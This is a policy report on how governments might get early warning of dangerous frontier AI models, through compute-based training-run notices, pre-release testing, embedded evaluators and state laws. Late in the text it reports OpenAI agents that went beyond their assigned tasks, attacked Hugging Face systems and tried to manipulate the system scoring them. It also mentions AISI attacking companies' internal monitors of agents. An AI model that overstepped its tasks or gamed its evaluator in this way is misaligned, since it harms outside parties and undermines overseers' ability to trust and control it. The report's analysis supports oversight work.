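Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because AISI needed a test hard enough to show what the new models could do. Diario TI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was tested from 10 to 13 November. If that is right, AISI published 18 days after the tests ended, compared with the two days allowed for clearance in the worked example. Ministers and the NCSC may have heard the results long before the public did. According to the Cabinet Office statement quoted by ITPro, AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public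 release, so there could have been a private warning in early September. The content and date of any such warning are unknown.

The public advice still came early enough for some threats. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so an ordinary criminal who subscribed to the released version did not have the same tool. Models with freely available weights are a greater worry, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that these models lag the best ones by four to six months, and expected them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's first release, they would catch up between early January and early March, so the December advice gave organisations roughly one to three months' notice. That should be enough to disconnect old systems and install updates, but not to redesign a large network.

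### What a minister can do without power to stop a release

A minister who has a finding but no legal power to block the release can still ask the developer to change its plans. The American government did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in June, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. A British minister could make the same request but would have less leverage, because OpenAI is based in the United States and the American government is most able to cause it trouble. The request should also be specific, such as two more weeks with partners or a stronger filter against one kind of attack, so that the developer can comply without cancelling the launch.

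Restricting a model can backfire if it keeps out defenders. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. It was concerned about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power for all its users. Adding users would have created more places from which the model could leak, but it would also have helped more people find flaws before criminals did. On 2 June Anthropic announced an even larger expansion after working with the American government and others for several weeks. It isn't clear how far officials had changed their minds, or why.

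A minister can therefore also ask for access on behalf of the organisations most at risk, as British officials did for banks. Arranging access takes longer than issuing a warning because the developer has to vet each organisation, and each organisation needs someone who knows how to use the model. It would work within the shorter notice periods in the table only if the government had agreed on a list of organisations in advance.

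Officials can warn operators without the developer's cooperation, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it. Even then, they may be able to tell a power company to bring forward its updates without naming the model or the finding. But without evidence, a manager has to decide whether to spend money on the officials' word alone. If nothing visible happens after the launch, managers may take the next warning less seriously. A private briefing for a few security chiefs with clearance would be more convincing, but public advice reaches the thousands of smaller organisations where no one has clearance.

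Ministers have the most control over the government's own systems. They can have departments install overdue updates, disconnect equipment that nobody can repair and check that backups work. They can do this without a company's consent and before a finding becomes public. Much of this work will take longer than the notice they get, so it is best done before the next model arrives. Even with only a day left, a minister can make sure the NCSC and the largest hospitals have staff on duty through the launch with the authority to disconnect a system if an attack begins.

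## Rules that require notice of large training runs

Many of the repairs a minister might order take longer than any testing window. Training a frontier model can take months, so a government that knew about the training run could start preparing before the model was ready to test. In October 2023 the US president ordered the commerce secretary to require developers to report large training runs. That order lasted until January 2025, and the European Union has required notice since August 2025.

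### The parts of a notification rule

Governments don't want notice of every training run, since even students train small models, so the rules need a threshold. Both the American and the European rules base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, but a developer has to reserve chips in advance and can estimate how many operations they will perform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

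The rule also needs a trigger, which can be the plan for a run, its start or its completion. Notice at the planning stage gives the government the most time, but a company can claim it hadn't yet decided to do the run. Completion is easier to prove, though by then the model may be close to release. The rule must set a deadline, either counted from the trigger or fixed in the calendar, and list the facts to report. That list can be as short as a single number or can include security measures and test results. The recipient matters because a notice to a trade department doesn't help hospitals until someone forwards it. Without a penalty, a company loses little by not reporting a run that officials have no other way of discovering.

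| Part | US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024 | EU AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | A run under way or planned; the proposed rule looked six months ahead | The model meets the threshold, or the developer learns that it will |
| Deadline | Four fixed dates a year, under the proposed rule | Two weeks |
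| Facts to report | Training plans, security, ownership of the weights, results of adversarial tests | Estimated compute and the method of estimating it |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Penalty | None in the order's section or the proposed rule | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. The order defined these as large, broadly useful models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company can't be sure before training whether its model will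 fit that description. Until the secretary set other technical conditions, the order instead used a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The secretary was to require these companies to tell the government about any "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They would also have to report who held the model's weights and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Those tests covered help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events and self-replication. Because the duty was continuous, the government could learn about a training run first and about the resulting model's dangerous abilities later. The threshold was loosely drafted, though, because it applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations,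 while the duty also covered training that was only planned.

The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and fast enough internal connections. At half its maximum speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. The reports would have shown officials where the largest runs could take place, even if no developer had yet announced one. A separate provision required the commerce secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model.

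The main reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a think tank, describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. One of these powers is to demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the military. The Act was an awkward basis for an early warning. When the Commerce Department later justified its reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it wrote mostly about makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, who would need reliable and secure AI models. Only its last argument was that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use a model to develop weapons.

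The Act also forbids publication of the reports unless the president decides that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. This confidentiality may have made companies more willing to answer fully, but it kept their answers from the managers of hospitals and power companies.

### What companies reported

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. It went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The answers and the number of companies that replied don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the survey alerted the government to any models it didn't already know about.

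Companies may have had little to report. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that 10²⁶ operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had required for training. If so, the survey would mainly have collected plans and descriptions of data centres. That would suit early warning, because a government gains most from hearing about the first model above a threshold before anyone has trained it.

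A single survey soon goes out of date, so on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed quarterly reports. Each company would have had to email the bureau by the fifteenth of January, April, July and October with a list of any runs above 10²⁶ operations, or any large new clusters, that it planned in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

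After its first notice, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. Officials could then have distinguished a developer that had no large runs planned from one that had forgotten to report or chosen not to.

The proposal had two possible gaps. First, a company that decided in late April to start a run in May could have waited until 15 July to report it, though this would probably have been rare because developers have to reserve chips far ahead. The second gap concerned what counted as one run. The proposed threshold applied to "any AI model training run", and the definition of training included both initial training and later fine-tuning. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, only the total would exceed the threshold, and the proposal didn't clearly require the developer to add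 the two together.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in a copy collected in mid-November. There is no sign that the department completed it before President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, just under 15 months after Biden issued it.

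The Congressional Research Service says some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. Participation in the 2026 scheme is voluntary, so Trump's order doesn't include Biden's requirement that developers report training runs.

### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The European duty is part of a statute, the AI Act, so it doesn't depend on who holds a particular office. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as having "systemic risk", because it could cause large-scale harm, and puts extra duties on its developer.

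The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. A hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of full speed, would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It would pass the European threshold after about 14 days of training and the American one after about 145.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says developers should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, since companies allocate their chips before then. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the developer must track its actual and expected compute use and notify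 the Commission once it can tell that the model will pass the threshold.

Even on this reading, notice can arrive after training has begun. A developer that finished its estimate the day before the run could wait until day 13 of the run to give notice. By then the cluster in the example would have performed most of the 10²⁵ operations.

The guidelines are also not binding on developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and a company might argue there that a plan is too uncertain to count as knowledge. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that waits until the end of training to give notice risks a dispute with its regulator.

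### How developers estimate compute

The guidelines offer two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of use in seconds, H the highest number of operations a chip can perform per second, and U the average share of that maximum it achieves. The second method starts from the model. For many large language models,

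C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer would have to notify the Commission.

Developers may estimate compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ operations might end up using 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Tracking compute during the run should reveal this, but the developer would then give notice later than the guidelines envisage, which is before training.

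The developer must count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning, which closes the gap in the American proposal. If it uses an AI system to write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added to its staff's knowledge.

Developers can transfer a larger model's abilities to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's compute count can also leave out the compute used to train the larger one, so the smaller model could gain dangerous skills and stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate the smaller model as a systemic-risk model, but only after learning that it exists.

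The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on one large initial run as the same model. A company could apparently notify the Commission once, then release a series of more capable versions over the next year without another notice. If a version becomes good at hacking through later training rather than the initial run, the Commission can learn little from the original notice about when the danger will arrive.

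### What the notice contains

Under the guidelines, an ordinary notice includes the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. It need not include a release date or a forecast of what the model will be able to do. An official can tell from a figure such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ that a large model is coming, but not whether to warn banks or hospitals.

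A developer that disputes the classification, arguing that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, has to provide much more. The Commission expects actual or predicted test scores and strongly advises the developer to describe the model's size, data and training methods. The first notice may therefore be most informative about models whose developers think they pose no systemic risk. A developer can't escape the classification by promising good safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its argument. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also send the Commission fuller reports on their models.

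The maximum fine rises with the size of the company. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could face the alternative maximum of €15 million. There is no public record of a fine for a missing notice.

### Notifications since August 2025

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies to notify it by 16 August if they were planning or training a systemic-risk model, or had already trained one for later release. Developers of models already on the European market have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

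The Commission has apparently never published the number of notices it has received. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, but no list seems to have appeared. The Commission comes closest to giving a number in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which says that its AI Office has "received information" and held technical discussions with developers about assessing and reducing risks. This information could include dozens of notices or very few.

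Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including a compulsory summary of their training data. Smaller companies had sometimes been more forthcoming. Bertuzzi's summary of the complaint does not mention notices of training runs, so it is only indirect evidence that some notices may be missing.

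The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked about security, independent tests and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

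Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies, some from Chinese companies. These accounts don't show the Commission pursuing a company for failing to give notice of a run, or using a notice to prepare for a particular model. It may have used notices to decide which companies to question, but it hasn't said so.

The AI Office would have difficulty finding an unreported run with the staff it has. In June it had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

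The AI Office has other sources of information. A panel of 60 independent scientists can alert it to a model that deserves designation, and a company's employees can use a confidential channel to report violations. An employee is more likely than an outside scientist to know about a run before the model's release. Both sources were new when enforcement began. The panel had only recently held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

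### Runs outside the European duty

The Act applies to companies anywhere that offer models in the EU, so an American developer training a model in Texas has to notify the European Commission if it intends to offer the model in Europe. The duty does not appear to cover models that a company trains only for its own staff or only for American customers.

It is unclear whether any other country, or any American state, requires notice of a training run. Britain and the United States can't count on seeing the European notices, because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to share them with other governments. AISI could be preparing for a model without knowing that its developer had notified the Commission months earlier.

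## Whether notice during training warns earlier than testing before release

A government can hear about a training run months before any tester gets the model. The lead time depends on the size of the run, the speed of the developer's computers and the event that triggers the notice.

### The lead time for a large run

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the developer achieves 40% of that maximum, the cluster performs

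100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

At this speed, a training run passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 3 days and the 2023 US executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ after about 29 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 145 days.

After this initial training, the developer trains the model further, tests it and prepares the launch. The table below is based on 60 days for these steps, which may be too little, since Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of the same class. It is also based on the assumptions that the developer settles its plans 30 days before the run starts and that a minister hears of the notice on the day the developer sends it. The smaller run, of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, takes about 17 days.

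| When the developer gives notice | Days before public release, run of 5 × 10²⁶ | Days before public release, run of 6 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| At the plan | 235 | 107 |
| On passing 10²⁵ | 202 | 74 |
| On passing 10²⁶ | 176 | No notice |
| At the end of initial training | 60 | 60 |

A two-week deadline like the European one could shorten any of these figures by up to 14 days. Even so, all of them are far longer than the week or so that government testers have typically had with Anthropic's models, and longer than the four weeks METR had with GPT-5. For the larger run, notice at 10²⁶ would come 169 days before a one-week testing window opened.

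Faster computers would reduce the gain. A cluster ten times as fast would finish the larger run in about two weeks, and notice at 10²⁶ would fall from 176 days to 72. But developers may well use the extra speed for bigger runs, which would still take months.

### What a government can do with a bare notice

Officials learn from a notice that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do, which the developer may not know either. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover a model's capabilities only after its training or even its release. He expected regulators to deal with five to ten companies, each able to train a frontier model once or twice a year. That would mean 5 to 20 notices a year, and a minister can't ask every hospital to rush its security updates as often as 20 times a year.

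Some preparations can begin before anyone knows what the model can do. AISI took five months to build its hardest cyber test, so 176 days' notice would be enough to build another, but 60 days would not. The institute can start without notice because another model is always coming, but a date would help it decide which test to finish first.

Officials could also help the developer protect the model from theft, and notice during training has a clear advantage over testing before release for this purpose. A company can reduce the risk of misuse by withdrawing a model from its customers, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that this does not reduce the risk that someone steals the weights. That risk exists as soon as the developer has trained the model. A test a week before launch is therefore too late to prompt better security, whereas notice of the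 training plan leaves time to improve security before the model is worth stealing.

Belfield proposed that companies describe their security to the government, and thought they might eventually need advice from intelligence agencies. In 2024, he wrote, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably keep out criminal gangs and stop its own insiders, but not the most capable states.

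### Why compute is a weakening guide

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that bigger training runs produce more dangerous models. That assumption was reasonable for years. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. He acknowledged that the case for compute-based regulation would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or the benefits of scale ran out.

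GPT-5, one of the models he expected governments to test, broke the pattern. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI judged that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, because outsiders don't know exactly how much compute either model took.

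The reason is the training that follows the initial run. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for all later training. From around September 2024, new techniques made later training far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut initial training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of initial training and $2 million of later training match what previously took $200 million and $2 million. The exact saving is uncertain and depends on the task.

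A tenfold saving in computation is enough to take a model below a reporting threshold. Suppose a model once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a certain skill at hacking. Its developer would have had to report it under the American rule proposed in 2024. With the new techniques, another developer might reach the same skill with little more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have to report the model.

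In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure Belfield gives, most of these models took less than 6 × 10²⁵. The smaller run in the table is at the top of that range. A government relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ would have received no notice of most of the best models up to September 2025. The European threshold would have given notice of many of them, but with much less lead time than the 145-day run suggests.

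Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary. OpenAI had limited its compute partly because it was short of time and good training data and faced competitive pressure to release a model. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up reinforcement learning, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It is not established whether GPT-6 Astra did. If Epoch AI was right, total training compute has become more informative again, but a larger share of it is used late in training, so an ability could emerge in the last weeks before release, long after the developer sent its notice.

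Some of the improvement doesn't depend on training. A user can get more from a finished model by letting it work for longer, as AISI found when it gave models larger token budgets. Measuring training compute would miss that gain.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. According to Epoch AI, compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of one year's largest run would be a twenty-fifth of the largest run two years later, and officials would receive notice of many ordinary models. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time to prevent this. But better techniques reduce the compute needed for any given skill, so each increase would also let more capable models pass without notice.

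Compute still has the practical advantage that an outsider can check it. Large runs need enormous data centres, and Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised reports on how intensively these are used. He also describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an unreported run, though the auditor learns nothing about the work itself. These outside checks can't show how good the resulting model will be at hacking.

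### Forecasts, tests during training and other thresholds

A developer could file a forecast of its model's capabilities with its notice. Belfield proposes that notices develop into risk assessments that include evidence of the capabilities the company expects, details of its security and a plan for testing. The company might estimate a 60% chance that its model will be able to break into a well-defended network without help. A minister could do more with that estimate than with the amount of computation used in training, such as 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

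A developer's forecast might be wrong, though. Even AISI, which has no product to sell, expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and two did. Developers would also have some reason to forecast low, since a frightening estimate invites scrutiny. Officials could compare each forecast with later test results and give less weight to forecasts from companies that regularly underestimated their models. They would need results from several models per company, and the methods might have changed by then.

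Tests at set points during the run would provide evidence instead. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended evaluating models during development because new capabilities can appear at that stage. Suppose testers receive a checkpoint after each quarter of the 145-day run and need ten days to test it and tell a minister. If the third checkpoint, from day 109, can break into networks that earlier ones could not, the minister hears on day 119, which is 86 days before the public release on day 205.

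The same schedule gives less warning of an ability that comes from reinforcement learning. If the ability first appears in a checkpoint from day 175, the minister hears on day 185 and has 20 days before release. That is still more than the typical testing window allows, and it is enough to install existing security updates across a group of hospitals if that takes two weeks, as estimated earlier.

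A checkpoint from the initial run can also understate the finished model's abilities. It hasn't yet learned to use tools or follow instructions reliably, so it may fail a long hacking task that the released model completes. Testers could briefly train the checkpoint further first, but this would take more days and more help from the developer. A failure at this stage is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe, but a success is worth reporting immediately.

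Governments would need many more testers to test frequently. If they tested five checkpoints from each of 5 to 20 runs a year, they would have to do 25 to 100 rounds of tests.

Asking developers for their own results would cost a government less than running its own tests. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that such policies set out when to evaluate models, including during training, and when to halt development. Companies that follow these policies already have early results and would only need to share them. The government would have to trust the company's methods, but it could reserve its own testers for models with surprising results.

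A threshold based on a developer's spending would avoid some of the problems with one based on compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's training run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, but its spending on research compute was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a spending threshold would still have covered OpenAI. It would also have counted experiments, most of which a threshold based on the final training run misses. Experiments used most of the company's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. But annual spending covers everything a company is working on, so officials can't tell from it which model is coming or when.

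The rule could also apply to particular companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, reserve some duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. A revenue threshold would keep such a company covered even if it trained its next model more efficiently, but it would miss a well-funded new developer with no customers, no matter how capable its model was. The rule could avoid this problem by covering any developer that passes either a revenue threshold or a compute threshold.

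### Risks that appear during development

All the lead times so far end with public release, which is too late an end date for harm that a model causes during development. On 12 October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* stated that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

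In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later cited the incident as a reason to slow down. He said the agents went beyond their assigned tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system scoring them, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The attack did little tangible damage, but it happened during testing, so a warning timed to a product launch would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

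Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. This ordinary work can carry risks too. If a model helps to design its successor, the next dangerous ability may arrive sooner than the developer expects. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from research accelerated by AI.

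This kind of notice is required when a developer discovers a danger, so it applies even to a training run efficient enough to stay below a compute threshold. The government also learns what the danger is. But the developer has to notice the danger and then admit to it, and a British minister would depend on the US government to pass on a warning from an American company.

American officials have adopted a narrower version of the idea. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The final phase, reporting, includes notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover only agents that act without instruction, so they would not apply to a model that showed new hacking ability while staying within its instructions.

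AISI's plan is also voluntary. It followed the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute wants to establish best practice with developers, which might later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. The plan can start without a new law, but developers can decline to tell the institute about a training run.

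### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. As a first step, he wanted frontier companies to take in outside evaluators throughout development, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI pledged to match it.

According to NDTV Profit, the evaluators would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They would investigate incidents and examine the company's training process as well as its finished models. They could publish their findings independently, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Amodei also suggested checkpoints at certain levels of capability, which a model could pass only with evidence that it was safe in specified ways.

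An evaluator working at the company could give earlier warning mainly because they would not have to wait for a testing window. If they were there from the first day of the 145-day run, they could see the worrying result from day 109 as soon as the staff did, and would know from internal discussions whether the company took it seriously. They would also notice if a developer got a large improvement from a small run, which a compute threshold would miss.

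But being free to publish does not oblige evaluators to tell a minister. Publishing a finding about an unrepaired flaw could also be harmful, and security restrictions might then delay the findings a government most needs. The scheme would give better warning if evaluators had a private way to report to officials, with a deadline, and did not need the company's permission to use it. Some evaluators would also need security clearance to judge a model's advice about weapons.

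Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most practical problems with today's systems, but says even the standard Anthropic is trying to set for the industry is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an evaluator could truthfully report that a company was following its own rules while a serious danger went unaddressed. Evaluators would therefore need to choose and run their own tests as well as check the company's work.

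It is harder to establish how much of this is in place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards his proposed principles for legislation, but a company's own account is not enough to establish whether outsiders are getting what they need. To rely on the scheme, a government would need to know when the evaluators started, which training runs they could see and whom they were free to tell. No embedded evaluator is yet known to have warned a government about a model in training.

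In July 2026 government testers at AISI published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, the systems that watch what AI agents do. Such testing helps a company catch an agent that misbehaves before release, but it doesn't necessarily give AISI information about the next training run.

OpenAI has also changed its own procedures. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspired for these documents to eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, and said it was still working on a framework. By 18 November, OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before moving from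 research to internal use, and another before going to outside users, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

These reviews could trigger notice to a government. The company would already have gathered its evidence, and officials would learn something about the model's abilities and safeguards as well as its size. If Anthropic had given such notice when its staff began using Mythos Preview, governments would have heard about the model 42 days before the announcement.

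## Proposals to make notice and testing a legal duty

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides how much notice a government gets, whereas a law can set a minimum. One way to compare laws is by the latest date on which a developer can hand over its information and still comply. A law that lets the developer wait until the day of release guarantees no advance notice, however good the information is.

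### Reports due by the day of release

The European Union's Code of Practice describes how developers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs it must write a model report for the European Commission's AI Office. The report covers the risks the company looked for, its test results, any findings by outside evaluators, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. An official could do far more with this report than with an Article 52 notice, which may contain little besides a compute estimate.

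But a company doesn't have to submit the model report until it places the model on the European market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it supplies a shorter interim one. Because the deadline depends on the European launch, a company could comply even if it submitted the report weeks after releasing the model in the United States.

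California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, so state officials may see it no earlier than the public. Another clause could give officials earlier notice. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

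Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of the same class. Three months is at most 92 days, so a quarterly summary would have reached California at least 13 days before that release, provided Anthropic had assessed the model by then and included it. If a model is in internal use for only six weeks, the summary could easily come after the launch.

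New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's usual 15 days, and requires large developers to register with the state. Officials can use the register to see which companies to watch, but not when the next model is coming. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An auditor may well find a danger before a launch, but the state gets advance notice only if someone is required to report the finding before the launch.

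Incident reports can also give early notice, since a model may misbehave in testing long before its release. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested the existing rules. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the European rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved.

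### Registration in China

Since 15 August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required a company to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The registration procedure comes from older rules on algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts and give officials 30 working days to process a complete application. In practice, though, companies wait for clearance before opening a new chatbot to the public.

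The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Its public lists give the date of each registration but not of the application, so an outsider can't calculate the average wait. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later. Registration can't explain all of that delay, because the measures had been in force for only 16 days by then.

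The Chinese government therefore learns of a public service before it launches, often well before. But a technical standard issued for these assessments in 2024 dealt mainly with the content of a model's output, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into networks. The measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

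### Britain's promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Testing was voluntary, and Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee had already raised concerns before the election about press reports that AISI could not get some models before release.

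After winning the election, Labour began drafting a bill on frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported that by September 2025 the government had apparently not published even a consultation.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He also said AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek. In August he declined to rule out statutory testing and told Reuters ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary framework no longer protected the public. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western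 companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A few weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

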